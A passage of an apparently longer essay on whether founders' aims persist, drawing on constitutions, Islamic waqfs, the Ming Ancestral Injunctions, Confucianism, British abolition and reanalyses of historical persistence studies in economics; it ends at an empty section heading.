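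Chile's 1980 constitution also outlasted the regime it was written to serve. The dictator Augusto Pinochet commissioned it to entrench authoritarian rule, but democratic governments later kept it and amended it heavily. The Dominican Republic, by contrast, adopted 29 constitutions after 1844 while, according to the researchers, its government remained authoritarian throughout. If a ruler's aim was to preserve that kind of government, it was achieved even though the constitution was repeatedly replaced.

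Amendments usually change little at a time. Elkins and colleagues compared constitutions on 92 characteristics and found a correlation of 0.98 between a constitution's text before and after a year with amendments, against 0.53 between a constitution and its replacement. But small changes can accumulate over a century, and South Korean politicians have several times used the amendment procedure to rewrite the whole constitution. Comparing texts would also miss neglect and reinterpretation, which don't change the wording. To measure fidelity, researchers would have to decide what the drafters' aims were and check what governments did about each.

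### The Ming Ancestral Injunctions

Hongwu, the first emperor of China's Ming dynasty, reigned from 1368 to 1398 and spent more than twenty years on the Ancestral Injunctions, a set of instructions for his descendants. He completed the first version in 1373, revised it several times and issued the final one in 1395. The instructions regulated the imperial family and court, and he forbade his heirs to change a single word.

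No later Ming emperor openly repealed the Injunctions. But one of Hongwu's sons soon used them to justify a rebellion, which his father can't have intended. He cited a passage that let princes march against treacherous ministers, and by 1402 he had taken the throne from the new emperor, his nephew. Hongwu had also abolished the office of chancellor and forbidden anyone to restore it, but later emperors came to rely on grand secretaries, who did much of a chancellor's work without the title.

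The costliest rules concerned princely stipends. Hongwu gave his male descendants an income in grain for life and kept them out of ordinary occupations. He set no limit on how many could claim it. In 1562 an official named Lin Run warned the court that the stipends came to 8.53 million *shi* of grain a year (a *shi* was roughly 100 litres), while the whole empire sent 4 million to the capital. Officials paid the stipends late and partly in nearly worthless paper money, and eventually reduced them. Many of the emperor's distant relatives ended up poor, and for generations the law barred them from earning a living. Hongwu's attempt to provide for his family therefore partly backfired.

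### The waqf

Islamic waqfs are a better test than a single dynasty's rules because there were so many of them. A waqf was a trust in which an owner permanently gave up property so that its income would pay for a chosen service. From about the eighth century, waqfs across the Middle East paid for mosques, soup kitchens and inns, and one was founded in 1745 to run a lighthouse on the Romanian coast. A manager carried out the founder's instructions under a local judge's supervision.

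Kuran (2001), in *The Provision of Public Goods under Islamic Law*, calls the governing principle "static perpetuity" and argues that it may have helped hold back the region's economy. He imagines a rich waqf supporting an inn for travelling merchants. Two centuries later the trade routes move and the inn stands empty. Unless the founder had foreseen this, the manager could not spend the money on a port, or even on another inn. The income would eventually go to the poor, because poor relief was every waqf's fallback purpose. Ottoman deeds usually listed some changes the manager could make, but only one set of them was allowed unless the founder had said otherwise.

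In 1789 the manager of a large charitable complex decided against hiring a money changer, although some employees wanted one to cope with growing business. The founder had set up the complex 237 years earlier, and the manager had to presume that she would have opposed any expense she had not mentioned.

Founders had sensible reasons to accept such rigidity. A manager with wide powers could embezzle or waste the property, and strict instructions did little harm in a slowly changing economy. Founders also often wanted to protect their wealth, and rulers were reluctant to seize property that religious law made sacred. A waqf could provide an income for the founder's family as well as a public service. However, its sacredness also made the rules dangerous to criticise.

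Several historians think the system was much more flexible than its law. Miriam Hoexter, in *Adaptation to changing circumstances*, studied the largest public foundation in Ottoman Algiers. The law allowed managers to exchange property or lease it permanently in exceptional cases, when buildings had decayed, but in the last decades of Ottoman rule they did so with sound buildings too. Ronald Jennings found that founders in sixteenth-century Trabzon sometimes told managers to use their own judgement, and that the courts tolerated a wide range of changes. Haim Gerber describes a mosque whose congregation had moved away. A Palestinian jurist ruled that there was room for disagreement about giving its endowment to another mosque, which in practice allowed a reasonable transfer.

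Kuran accepts these cases but denies that they show the rule was harmless. A manager who wanted a change needed a cooperative judge, and relatives who had lost an inheritance to the waqf might sue. Changes that managers avoided for fear of a lawsuit would not appear in court records. He also thinks routine evasion weakened respect for the system and made it easier for nineteenth-century governments to confiscate waqf property. Other scholars put more of the blame on governments, including colonial ones.

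The critics have shown that a determined manager could often adapt. Whether managers adapted enough is much harder to settle, because Kuran's argument depends partly on changes that never happened. But his argument doesn't require an unbreakable rule, since fewer useful changes would have happened if each one required an ambiguous deed and a friendly judge.

Fixed terms did the clearest damage in cash waqfs, which lent out money and spent the interest on charity. Cizakca (2010), in *Ottoman Cash Waqfs Revisited*, analysed the registers of cash waqfs in Bursa from 1555 to 1823. Kuran reports that Cizakca found only a fifth of cash waqfs lasted more than a century, and that he attributed this to their having to keep lending rates fixed. When market rates rose, some managers in Bursa profited from the founders' fixed rates by borrowing from their own waqfs and lending the money to moneylenders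 in Ankara and Istanbul at a higher rate.

### The Ford Foundation

The trustees of the Ford Foundation faced the opposite problem, because their charter permitted almost anything they might plausibly have funded. Henry Ford's grandson, Henry Ford II, resigned from the board in 1976, complaining that the foundation owed its existence to capitalism but that its work showed little recognition of this.

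The Ford Foundation clearly drifted from the family's views. It is much less clear that it drifted from its written purpose, since the charter did not mention capitalism and the trustees could reasonably believe that their grants served the public welfare. The Fords had relied on later trustees to share their unwritten assumptions. A clause about free enterprise might have slowed the change, but later trustees would still have decided what it meant.

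Some donors limit mission drift by having their foundations spend everything and close within a few decades. *The Base Rate of Longtermism Is Bad* notes that such foundations have gained favour over perpetual ones, citing the Gates Foundation as an example. Any longer-term influence then has to come through what the grants achieve.

### Benedictine houses

Benedict of Nursia wrote his Rule for monks in the sixth century, and Benedictine monks still live under it. Its 73 chapters are fairly detailed, but Benedict often told his successors where they could depart from them. For example, he specified which psalms to sing at each service, then invited anyone who disliked the arrangement to devise a better one, as long as the monks sang all 150 psalms every week. Abbots could also increase food and drink when the work was heavy, and choose clothing to suit the climate.

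Benedict also planned for bad successors. Monks chose their own abbot, but Benedict wanted the local bishop or neighbouring abbots to intervene if the monks conspired to elect one who would tolerate their vices. This gave a monastery enforcers who were not under the abbot's authority and would not benefit from his laxity.

None of this prevented drift. Many houses grew rich and comfortable. In 1098 a group of monks left one of them to found Cîteaux, where they meant to follow the Rule more strictly. They could do so because the text still existed and everyone accepted its authority. Critics of the Ford Foundation had no comparable document to return to. A fixed text may therefore help people return to an aim after a lapse, even when it fails to prevent the lapse.

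The Rule could not protect monasteries from a hostile state. Henry VIII's government closed every monastery in England between 1536 and 1540. Benedictine life continued elsewhere because there were many houses, most of them outside his reach, and each largely governed itself. Survivorship bias also makes the order's long life weak evidence that it was well designed, since other founders wrote monastic rules that few people now remember.

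### The US Constitution

The text of the US Constitution is very hard to amend, but institutions adapt its meaning. Three-quarters of the states must approve an amendment. *The World's Most Difficult Constitution to Amend?* reports that studies using different measures agree that it is among the hardest constitutions to change.

Judges have done much of the updating instead, although the Constitution does not explicitly give them the power to strike down laws. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex, shows how amendments and court rulings can substitute for each other. Congress sent it to the states in 1972, and too few ratified it in time. According to Law & Liberty's *The Price of an Unchanging Constitution*, one likely reason is that Supreme Court decisions in the same decade made it harder to argue that the amendment would change the law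 much.

The Constitution mostly fixes how Americans make decisions rather than what they decide. *America's Amoral Constitution* argues that none of its principles is inviolable and that all its rules can be amended. Even the clause that looks most permanent, the guarantee of an equal vote in the Senate, lets a state give up that vote by consent. Rules about procedure probably go out of date more slowly than rules about railways or stipends, and rival parties can accept the same procedure while hoping for different results. But founders who fix only the procedure give up much of their control over the results.

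Whether the US Constitution has preserved its founders' aims depends on which aims we consider. The country still has regular elections and a divided government. But the federal government does far more than most of the founders expected, and the protections some of them wanted for slavery are gone.

The US Constitution is a poor model for anyone who wants to write a lasting text. In *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009) find it low on flexibility, inclusion and detail, the three features they expect to help a constitution last. They compare it to Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122 despite smoking until she was 117. The Articles of Confederation are a more typical example of rigidity. Amending them required every state to agree, which never happened, and they lasted eight years.

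### A toy model of survival and drift

Suppose a vehicle with fixed rules fails at a constant rate of 2% a year and serves its founder's aim for as long as it exists. The aim then lasts 1/0.02 = 50 years on average.

Suppose an adaptable vehicle has a 0.5% chance each year of failing and a 1% chance of drifting permanently from its aim. Either event stops it from serving the aim, so the combined rate is about 1.5% a year, and the aim lasts 1/0.015 ≈ 67 years on average. If the chance of drift rises to 2% a year, the combined rate is about 2.5% and the average falls to 40 years.

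The adaptable design does better when its failure rate plus its drift rate is lower than the fixed design's failure rate. With these numbers, the two designs do equally well when drift is 1.5% a year.

| Design | Failure per year | Drift per year | Average life of the vehicle | Average years serving the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2% | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Adaptable, slow drift | 0.5% | 1% | 200 | 67 |
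| Adaptable, fast drift | 0.5% | 2% | 200 | 40 |
| Adaptable, fast drift, 1% yearly chance of reform | 0.5% | 2% | 200 | 86 |

The last row adds the possibility that reformers restore a lost aim, as the monks of Cîteaux tried to do. Even a 1% chance of reform each year more than doubles the time that the vehicle serves its aim, because a drifted vehicle usually lasts long enough for someone to reform it.

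In the model, an institution's survival can also be poor evidence that it has kept its aim. After 200 years, about 37% of the adaptable vehicles with slow drift would still exist, but only about 5% of the original number would still have their aim, so roughly seven in eight survivors would have lost it.

The value of an adaptable design also depends on what surviving vehicles do after they drift. An adaptable vehicle with slow drift serves its aim for an average of 67 years, then does something else for an average of 133 more. If each of those later years does an eighth as much harm as a faithful year does good, the adaptable design is worth 67 − 133/8 ≈ 50 good years, the same as the fixed one. If each does half as much harm, the harm cancels all the good. But a founder who would mildly approve of what her successors turn to should accept more drift. The Ford family's verdict on the foundation's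 adaptable design depends largely on how much they disliked its later grants compared with how much they valued its early ones.

This also gives a rough argument for a closing date. If a drifted foundation does as much harm each year as a faithful one does good, the founder should want it to close once it is more likely than not to have drifted. With a 1% chance of drifting each year, that happens after 69 years.

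Real figures can replace some of the invented ones. At a constant rate, a 70% chance of lasting 50 years means a failure rate of about 0.7% a year, and a 13% chance means about 4%. An easily amended constitution would therefore serve a drafter's aim for longer unless the chance of amendments defeating that aim exceeded about 3.3% a year, or roughly once every 30 years. For a broad aim, such as keeping elected government, drift might well be slower than that. It could be much faster for a particular clause that frustrates a sitting president. Brazil's politicians, for example, removed the ban on immediate presidential re-election from their 1988 constitution within nine years. This comparison assumes that the amendment procedure caused the difference in survival, which Ginsburg and Melton's later work puts in doubt.

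Assuming a constant rate is another simplification. If half of constitutions end by age 18 at a constant rate, about 15% should reach 50. Elkins and colleagues report 19% in one part of their work and 25% in another. They find that the risk peaks at around ages 10 and 35 and seems to drop only towards 50. Constitutions may become more durable as people get used to them, or the fragile ones may end first.

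The rates also depend on the founder's circumstances. Faster social and economic change raises the failure rate of fixed rules by making them go out of date sooner, and untrustworthy successors raise the drift rate of an adaptable mission. Fixed rules therefore suit a founder who expects slow change and distrusts her successors. Waqf founders were often in that position, at least in the early centuries. A founder who expects rapid change and has a reliable way of choosing successors who share her aim should leave them more freedom. The choice is harder for a founder who expects rapid change and distrusts her successors.

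### A small fixed core with adaptable practice

The Benedictine and American cases suggest a compromise in which founders fix a few essentials and leave the rest to later generations. Whether this works best depends on what those essentials achieve.

Suppose that 0.5 percentage points of the fixed vehicle's 2% failure rate come from wars, theft and bad luck, which would affect any design. The other 1.5 points come from 15 clauses, each with a 0.1% chance a year of becoming so intolerable that people abandon the whole text. A founder who keeps only three of these clauses has a failure rate of 0.8%. If the three clauses halve the adaptable vehicle's 1% drift, the total is 1.3% and the aim lasts 77 years, longer than under either pure design without reform. If they don't reduce drift, the total is 1.8%, the aim lasts 56 years, and the founder would have done better with no fixed clauses. Fixed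 clauses help only when they reduce drift by more than they raise the failure rate, or when they give reformers something to return to.

The evidence for keeping the fixed core small is mixed. Alston and Correia (2022) argue that entrenchment and flexibility each have benefits, so the ideal level of entrenchment is somewhere in between, but that leaves open how much to fix. Longer constitutions tend to last somewhat longer, which counts against brevity, and the short American constitution is an outlier. Benedict's Rule, at 73 chapters, was not especially brief either.

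Successors' freedom may depend more on what the founder says about unforeseen cases than on the length of the founding text. When a waqf's deed didn't address a case, the manager could not act. Benedict expected abbots to use their discretion, and often told them what to preserve when they did.

Which clauses a founder fixes also matters. Hongwu's stipends would have been just as ruinous in a document a tenth as long. The safest clauses to fix are those that later people will rarely have a strong reason to break, and many of these are minor. Franklin's instruction to buy school medals has lasted more than two centuries partly because it costs so little to follow. A founder who wants to fix something more important should expect powerful people to want to change it eventually.

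## Whether influence depends on acting at an open moment

A founder's timing may matter as much as the rules she writes. MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that ideas and institutions often could take many forms early on but later become very difficult to change. He compares history to molten glass, which a glassblower can shape only until it cools. If he is right, a small effort at an open moment can achieve more than a large one later, and bad timing may partly explain many past failures.

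The US Constitution seems to fit this pattern. Americans ratified 12 of its 27 amendments by 1804 and then none for 61 years. But ten of those 12 were ratified together as the Bill of Rights. Three more amendments were also ratified within five years of the end of the Civil War. MacAskill allows for this kind of reopening, since cooled glass can melt again, but it means that an institution that has become hard to change may not stay that way.

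### Why early effort might count for more

Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory, makes the idea precise. An urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The share of red balls swings widely at first and then settles, but it could settle at any value. At every step, the expected final share equals the current share.

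Adding one red ball at the start therefore raises the expected final share of red from 1/2 to 2/3. Adding it when the urn already holds 50 balls of each colour raises the expected share only to 51/101, or about 0.505, so the early ball has roughly 34 times the effect.

Early effort can still fail in this model. Even with the extra ball at the start, red has a one-in-four chance of ending up in the minority, because later draws can outweigh that advantage. A large enough intervention also works at any stage. Adding 100 red balls to an urn with 50 of each color raises red's expected share to 75%, and removing every blue ball eliminates blue permanently.

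The urn model assumes that early success makes later success more likely and that nothing else affects the result. If an outside pressure kept pushing the share back towards a particular value, the early ball would make little difference to the final share. Much of the dispute over the abolition of slavery is about whether there was such a pressure.

The urn and the molten glass also suggest different timing, because the first ball matters most in the urn, while the last touch before setting matters most in the glass. French politicians wrote four constitutions between 1791 and 1799, an exceptionally open moment, but one never took effect and none of the others lasted 20 years.

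### China from the Hundred Schools to 1905

Confucius, who by tradition lived from 551 to 479 BC, wanted rulers to restore the rituals and social order of the early Zhou dynasty. He travelled between courts for years, but no ruler gave him lasting power. Imperial China later examined officials on his teachings, which he could hardly have expected, since neither the empire nor the examinations existed in his lifetime.

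His followers competed with many other groups, known as the Hundred Schools. Legalists thought people were selfish and recommended heavy punishments and a powerful army. Mohists wanted people to care about strangers as much as about themselves. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, MacAskill says the Mohists wore rags to save money and defended cities under siege. He treats this period as the model of an open moment. The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, points out that it was also a time of constant war between rival states, and thinks the absence of an empire helped keep so many views alive.

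In 221 BC the state of Qin, whose rulers had long followed Legalist advice, conquered its last rival. Its king became the First Emperor and announced that his dynasty would last ten thousand generations. In 213 BC his chancellor, Li Si, had officials burn privately owned copies of the Confucian classics and other schools' writings, so that scholars could not use the past to criticise the present. The emperor died in 210 BC, rebellions broke out, and the dynasty fell 15 years after the conquest, though an observer in 213 BC might well have concluded that Legalism had won for good. Scholars had hidden or memorised some of the banned texts, and the next dynasty, the Han, lifted the ban in 191 BC.

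The Legalists still got much of what they wanted. Han emperors kept the Qin's system of centrally appointed officials, its standard script and many of its laws. The First Emperor wanted to secure his family's rule, which ended almost at once, but his system of government long outlasted it.

The first Han emperor had little respect for Confucian scholars, and his early successors preferred a more hands-off style of government with Daoist roots. Confucianism gained official status under Emperor Wu, more than three centuries after Confucius died. In 136 BC Wu limited the court's official teaching posts to the five Confucian classics, and in 124 BC he gave the teachers 50 students to train as officials. He seems to have wanted loyal, educated administrators and a respectable justification for his rule. He also fought expensive wars and imposed state monopolies that many Confucians disliked. A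 later emperor, Xuan, scolded his heir for wanting to rely on Confucians alone.

A Happier World, a video channel that retells MacAskill's version of this history, oversimplifies when it says that every dynasty embraced Confucianism from then until 1912. After the Han dynasty ended in AD 220, Buddhism and Daoism shaped much of China's intellectual life for centuries, and several Tang emperors favoured Daoism.

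The Song philosopher Zhu Xi changed Confucianism more than anyone had for a thousand years, although MacAskill thinks Chinese culture had hardened by the Song dynasty (960–1279). Zhu Xi built a theory of the universe around Confucianism, partly in answer to Buddhism, and moved students' attention from the five classics to four shorter books. The government condemned his teaching as false learning shortly before he died in 1200. In 1313, China's Mongol rulers made his commentaries the standard for the civil service examinations. Students then memorised them to pass, although Zhu Xi had complained that students cared more about passing examinations than about becoming better people.

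MacAskill could reply that Zhu Xi had to present his ideas as an interpretation of Confucius, and that a Song scholar who tried to revive Mohism would have failed. This is plausible, but it means that mainly the choice of authority became fixed, while what that authority stood for could still change a great deal.

Zhu Xi's commentaries remained the standard in the civil service examinations for almost 600 years. In 1905 the Qing court abolished the examinations, hoping that modern schools would strengthen the country and save the dynasty, which fell in 1912. The examinations had survived centuries of complaint, but the court could end them with a single order once it lost faith in them.

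Confucian teaching is one of the best examples of an idea that lasted. But most of the people who passed it on were trying to solve the problems of their own time, and none of them could have predicted how their successors would use it.

### The Albigensian Crusade

The Qin suppressed its rivals for less than a decade, whereas the Church campaigned against the Cathars in southern France for more than a century and succeeded.

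Pope Innocent III called the crusade against the Cathars of southern France after someone murdered his envoy there in 1208. He wanted to destroy the heresy and punish the nobles who protected it. He died in 1216, and when the fighting ended in 1229, many Cathars were still alive. Inquisitors took over in the 1230s, questioning whole villages and keeping records that their successors could check. In 1244, after a long siege, the Church's allies captured the fortress of Montségur and burned about 200 Cathars. The last known Cathar preacher in the region died at the stake in 1321.

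Innocent could reasonably have foreseen this result, because he was trying to remove a belief rather than build something. As with the urn's blue balls, a belief that nobody holds or remembers cannot return, so a persecutor who eliminates it does not need later generations to share his aims. The Qin failed to do this because too many texts and scholars survived. Innocent's successors had an institution that outlived the war and kept paying people to search for remaining believers.

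The success against the Cathars was narrower than it looks. Some historians doubt that the Cathars were an organised sect, and think inquisitors mistakenly treated a looser set of local beliefs as one. Innocent also wanted a united Church, but by the 1560s Protestants controlled several towns in the same region.

Schliesser observes that most of MacAskill's examples of lasting values are, by MacAskill's own account, results of conquest. Conquerors can change a society whether its values are settled or still in flux, so their successes are poor evidence that acting at an open moment matters for people who have only arguments.

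### Brown's case that abolition was unlikely

British abolition is a better test, because the campaigners had no army. According to Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023), most eighteenth-century Britons who thought about the slave trade at all saw it as unalterable. In the late 1780s a small group in London began to campaign against it. Petitions and a sugar boycott spread quickly, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of the empire in 1833.

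MacAskill thinks slavery might have lasted far longer without this campaign, perhaps until today. He relies heavily on Christopher Leslie Brown, a historian at Columbia University whose book *Moral Capital* (2006) describes British antislavery as a historical accident. Brown explained his reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

Moral objections to slavery were old. Roman and medieval lawyers had considered it contrary to nature, and European thinkers had discussed natural rights for centuries, but nobody had started a movement to abolish slavery everywhere. Brown compares this inaction to that of people who walk past the homeless in winter, think it is awful and carry on to work. By the mid-eighteenth century some American Quakers had turned against slaveholding, and one of them, Anthony Benezet, was sending pamphlets across the colonies and to England. When American Quakers asked wealthy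 Quakers in London to lobby Parliament, the Londoners refused because they wanted to avoid controversy.

Brown thinks the American Revolution changed this. Colonists who objected to British taxes began to appeal to natural rights, because appealing to British rights meant accepting Parliament's authority. Quakers asked why enslaved people did not have the same natural rights. British writers called the colonists hypocrites for owning slaves, and colonists answered that British ships had brought the slaves to America. Neither side was proposing abolition, but both had treated slavery as something particular people were to blame for, so opposing it became a way to show virtue.

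Individuals then had to use the opportunity. Brown considers Thomas Clarkson the most important of them, because he was the first to think of a national public movement against the slave trade, and he worked on little else until 1807.

Brown thinks an abolitionist movement was unlikely to appear, but that once one existed, a law against the slave trade or slavery became far more likely, because campaigners were always there to take advantage of a friendly government. They got a chance in 1806, when several supporters of abolition took office after the prime minister, William Pitt, died. They got another after the Reform Act of 1832 gave more people the vote. Brown says neither change had much to do with slavery.

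Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown stresses how contingent the moment was, while MacAskill stresses how contingent the activists' choices were. The difference matters for anyone who wants to copy the abolitionists, because Clarkson could choose to start a campaign but could not have arranged for the American colonies to rebel.

### Economic and political pressures

The historian Eric Williams gave the classic economic explanation in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), arguing that Britain abandoned slavery because its Caribbean colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. Wyman-McCarthy says that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profitability, but that the claim about free-market ideas has held up better.

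MacAskill stresses how much abolition cost Britain. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation, about 40% of the government's annual spending, and suppressing other countries' slave trading cost almost 2% of national income a year for decades. Britain probably would not have paid so much to end a business that was already failing.

Brown adds that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it no longer paid. This is strong evidence that slavery would not have faded away on its own. It is weaker evidence against the view that slavery came to conflict with other people's economic interests, since Parliament could outvote the slaveholders. Brown accepts that slavery had become less profitable in some colonies, such as Barbados, and says historians have not settled how abolition was connected to the Industrial Revolution.

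*What We Owe the Past*, an essay in the journal *Logos*, argues that MacAskill dismisses Williams too quickly. MacAskill cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against the economic explanation, but Blackburn considers his own findings consistent with a strong version of it. The essay also criticizes MacAskill's admiring portrait of Benjamin Lay, an early Quaker campaigner, for leaving out that Lay, according to his biographer, attacked slavery as part of a wider rejection of market values.

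Enslaved people also put pressure on Parliament. The draft paper *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan, 2024) finds that members of Parliament were more likely to support abolition if they represented places where many residents owned slaves in colonies that had seen revolts. Leon-Ablan argues that exposure to revolts was close to random, which would mean that the revolts themselves changed votes. If the result holds up, the campaigners deserve less of the credit, but the outcome was still contingent, because a revolt could easily have failed to happen or come at another time.

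The historian David Eltis holds a middle position. He thinks the general spread of liberal ideas in north-western Europe made abolition very likely, because people who believed in equal rights would find it increasingly hard to defend slavery. MacAskill says the best evidence for this would be antislavery movements that arose independently in several countries, but he doesn't find any. The founder of the main French society, for example, got the idea from a visit to London.

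Haiti may be a better candidate than France for a route to abolition that did not depend on British reformers. The people enslaved there rose up in 1791 and ended slavery in what had been the richest slave colony in the Americas, without a campaign in London to prompt them. Their success suggests that such a route was possible, although planters elsewhere stayed in control for decades afterwards.

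### What each explanation implies about influence

The act of 1833 applied to about 800,000 enslaved people. The table shows how many person-years of slavery the campaign would have prevented if emancipation would have come later without it, assuming the number of enslaved people stayed the same. The delays are hypothetical, since nobody knows the real one.

| Explanation | Extra years of slavery without the campaign | Years of enslavement prevented |
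|---|---|---|
| Economic interests were already ending slavery | 10 | 8 million |
| Liberal ideas made abolition likely | 50 | 40 million |
| The movement was a rare accident | 150 | 120 million |

Even the lowest figure would have justified the campaigners' work many times over. This supports a point in Kelsey Piper's review of *What We Owe The Future*. She admires the abolitionists but doubts that their victory counts as a longtermist achievement. As with the Thirteenth Amendment, the near-term benefits were reason enough to act. She also notes that MacAskill's main argument concerns effects over thousands of years, while the historical successes he cites mostly cover a few hundred.

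The abolitionists were right about the direction of their influence but not its timing. Fowell Buxton, who led the campaign in Parliament, reportedly said in 1824 that he would be satisfied if slavery ended within 70 years. Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act nine years later.

They also failed to foresee some important consequences. The act forced most of the people it freed to work unpaid for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. Brown says that European governments later used the fight against slavery as an excuse for colonising Africa, where forced labour often continued under other names. The essay *Blood, Money and Endless Paper* asks why historians have concentrated on the passing of antislavery laws rather than on how officials carried them out. Dating the success to 1833 probably overstates how much of it the campaigners achieved.

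### Can anyone recognise an open moment?

Schliesser objects that MacAskill never offers a way to measure how open a society is. MacAskill thinks the present is unusually open because many moral views are competing and none has become dominant. But Schliesser notes that MacAskill's book also describes a homogeneous modern world with a single global culture.

Counting the competing views would not be enough to identify an open moment, because a society can be diverse and rigid at once. Swiss Catholics and Protestants settled into separate cantons in the sixteenth century, and the boundaries between them hardly moved for the next 300 years. Influence depends on how easily people change their minds, which we usually learn only after someone has tried to persuade them.

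Hindsight also makes it harder to judge which periods were open. China looked closed in 213 BC, but seven years later the Qin dynasty was gone. In 1750 almost nobody in Britain could have imagined a mass movement against slavery. If historians call a period open because something lasting came out of it, the claim that lasting influence comes from open periods is true by definition. In a fair test, historians would rate the openness of many periods using only evidence available at the time, and then check whether efforts in the periods they rated open had more lasting effects.

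Piper complains that MacAskill is sometimes satisfied with an existence proof, an example showing that something can happen. The abolitionists' example shows that a small group can change a society's values, but not how often such groups succeed. Piper asks how many governments founded with aims like those of the American Founders failed, and how many of those were in France alone.

Early choices don't always become permanent. The QWERTY keyboard is the usual example of a poor technical standard that stuck because it came first. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he had looked for plausible cases of technological lock-in and found almost none, partly because the evidence that QWERTY is worse than its main rival came from the rival's inventor.

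Good timing also does not help someone with the wrong aim. MacAskill recalls that the philosopher John Stuart Mill and his allies wanted Victorian Britain to save coal for future generations. They greatly underestimated how much coal there was, and MacAskill thinks that following their advice would have done harm by slowing the Industrial Revolution, so a Parliament more open to that advice would have made their mistake more harmful.

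Forethought warns against concluding from all this that the world will always stay open to influence. A roulette ball is unpredictable while the wheel spins, but it still ends up in one slot, and the world might likewise go suddenly from open to settled. That is possible, but we can't tell from the comparison how soon it would happen.

These objections are compatible with a more modest claim, that early choices are hard to reverse when an institution reproduces them. China's examinations did this by training the people who would teach and examine the next generation. Some openings are also easy to recognise. The delegates who met in Philadelphia in 1787 could tell, without a theory of history, that they could shape the new government more easily than their grandchildren could.

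Openings for moral change are harder to spot, and the abolitionists did not depend on predicting them. Benezet had his pamphlets ready before the colonists started arguing about natural rights, and later campaigners kept a lobby going for almost 50 years, so they could act when governments changed in 1806 and 1832. Anyone can copy that strategy without knowing when the next opening will come, though many groups that do will probably never get one.

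## Whether past events leave measurable effects centuries later

It is hard to settle whether the abolitionists made the difference, because nobody can rerun British history without Thomas Clarkson. Economists have tried to get around this problem by comparing places where something happened long ago with places where it didn't, and checking whether they still differ. The unaffected places show roughly what would have happened otherwise, so a sound study provides evidence about contingency as well as persistence.

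*Persistence studies* (Cioni, Federico and Vasta, 2022) defines such studies as articles that explain an outcome by permanent features of a place or by events at least 100 years earlier. Another survey, described in Broadstreet's *The Persistence of Historical Persistence*, used a minimum of ten years. Half of the causal claims it covered spanned decades and 47% spanned centuries.

### How a persistence study works

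Most of these studies estimate some version of this equation:

*yᵢ* = *α* + *βxᵢ* + *γ*′*zᵢ* + *uᵢ*

- *i* is a place, such as a town or a country.
- *yᵢ* is an outcome there today, such as the literacy rate.
- *xᵢ* measures the past event, for example how close the place was to a mission.
- *zᵢ* is a list of controls, such as rainfall and altitude, and *γ* holds the effect of each one.
- *α* is the outcome to expect where *x* and all the controls are zero.
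- *uᵢ* is everything else that affects the outcome.

The researcher finds the values of *α*, *β* and *γ* that best fit the data. The coefficient of interest is *β*, the difference in today's outcome associated with one more unit of the past event, among places with the same control values.

She also calculates a standard error, which is how much her estimate of *β* would typically vary by chance. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives the t-statistic. If the event had no effect and the places were independent of one another, the t-statistic would be above 2 or below −2 only about 5% of the time, so researchers usually call a t-statistic that far from zero significant. Persistence studies often report t-statistics of 4 or 5.

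A significant *β* may still reflect a common cause. Slave traders, for example, may have raided places that were already different. Researchers therefore look for an instrument, something that influenced where the event happened but could not have affected today's outcome in any other way. Nunn and Wantchekon, who studied the slave trade and mistrust in Africa, used distance from the coast. This instrument is open to doubt because living near the sea affects much more than exposure to slavers. However, they found that distance from the coast predicts trust only in Africa.

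### Why neighbouring places can mislead

Suppose a researcher has data on 100 towns in ten valleys, and the ten towns in each valley are identical. She has only ten independent observations. If she treats them as 100, her standard error will be too small by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, and a t-statistic she reports as 4 should be about 1.3.

Real neighbouring towns are similar rather than identical, but the problem can be just as bad. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map, each with a "historical" value and an unrelated "modern" value. Nearby towns had similar values of each, about as similar as in real data. A method that ignored location produced t-statistics beyond 2 in 38% of the simulations and beyond 4 in 8%. With that much similarity between neighbours, an average over the 250 towns was about as precise as an average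 over 12 independent ones.

Broad regional trends cause a separate problem. Many things in Italy change steadily from north to south, so any two of them will tend to correlate even if neither affects the other.

### Two reanalyses

The economist Morgan Kelly was among the first to check how much of the literature these problems affect. In *Understanding Persistence* (2020), Kelly applied three basic checks for spatial trends to 25 studies from leading journals. Effects typically fell by over half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant. Studies with a credible strategy for isolating causes held up no better than those reporting simple correlations.

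In a 2025 paper in the *Journal of International Economics*, Conley and Kelly reproduced one of the main regressions from each of 30 studies in leading journals, using a version with the full set of controls. They then made two changes.

First, they added variables for each place's location. Together these fit a smooth surface over the map, which can follow broad regional patterns in the outcome but not small local ones. A statistical penalty for extra variables limits how closely the surface can follow the data. The estimated effect of the past event then depends on differences that location alone does not explain.

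Second, they divided each map into a few large regions, usually four, and calculated standard errors as if observations were independent only across regions. Four regions provide little information, so the t-statistic has to exceed 3.2 instead of about 2.

They also designed two diagnostic tests. The placebo test replaces the past event with random noise that has a similar spatial pattern. Noise cannot have caused anything, so it should be statistically significant about 5% of the time. They could run this test on 24 studies, and in the original versions of 21 of them, the noise was significant more than 10% of the time. The synthetic outcome test keeps the real event but replaces today's outcome with a regional trend plus noise. It measures how often the event "explains" this invented outcome as well as it explains the real one.

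After both changes, only two of the 30 results were significant at the 5% level. One links trust today to old folk tales in which tricksters get punished. The other links the Spanish Inquisition's activity to income in Spanish towns today, and it was the only result that also passed the synthetic outcome test, though narrowly. But when Conley and Kelly estimated the Inquisition's effect separately in each region and combined the estimates, they could no longer distinguish it from zero. In 18 of the 27 studies that they could divide by region, the effect ran in the opposite direction in at least one region.

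Conley and Kelly stress that failing to find a significant effect does not show there is none. They think the legacies of history might be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand".

### Sevilla's more favourable verdict

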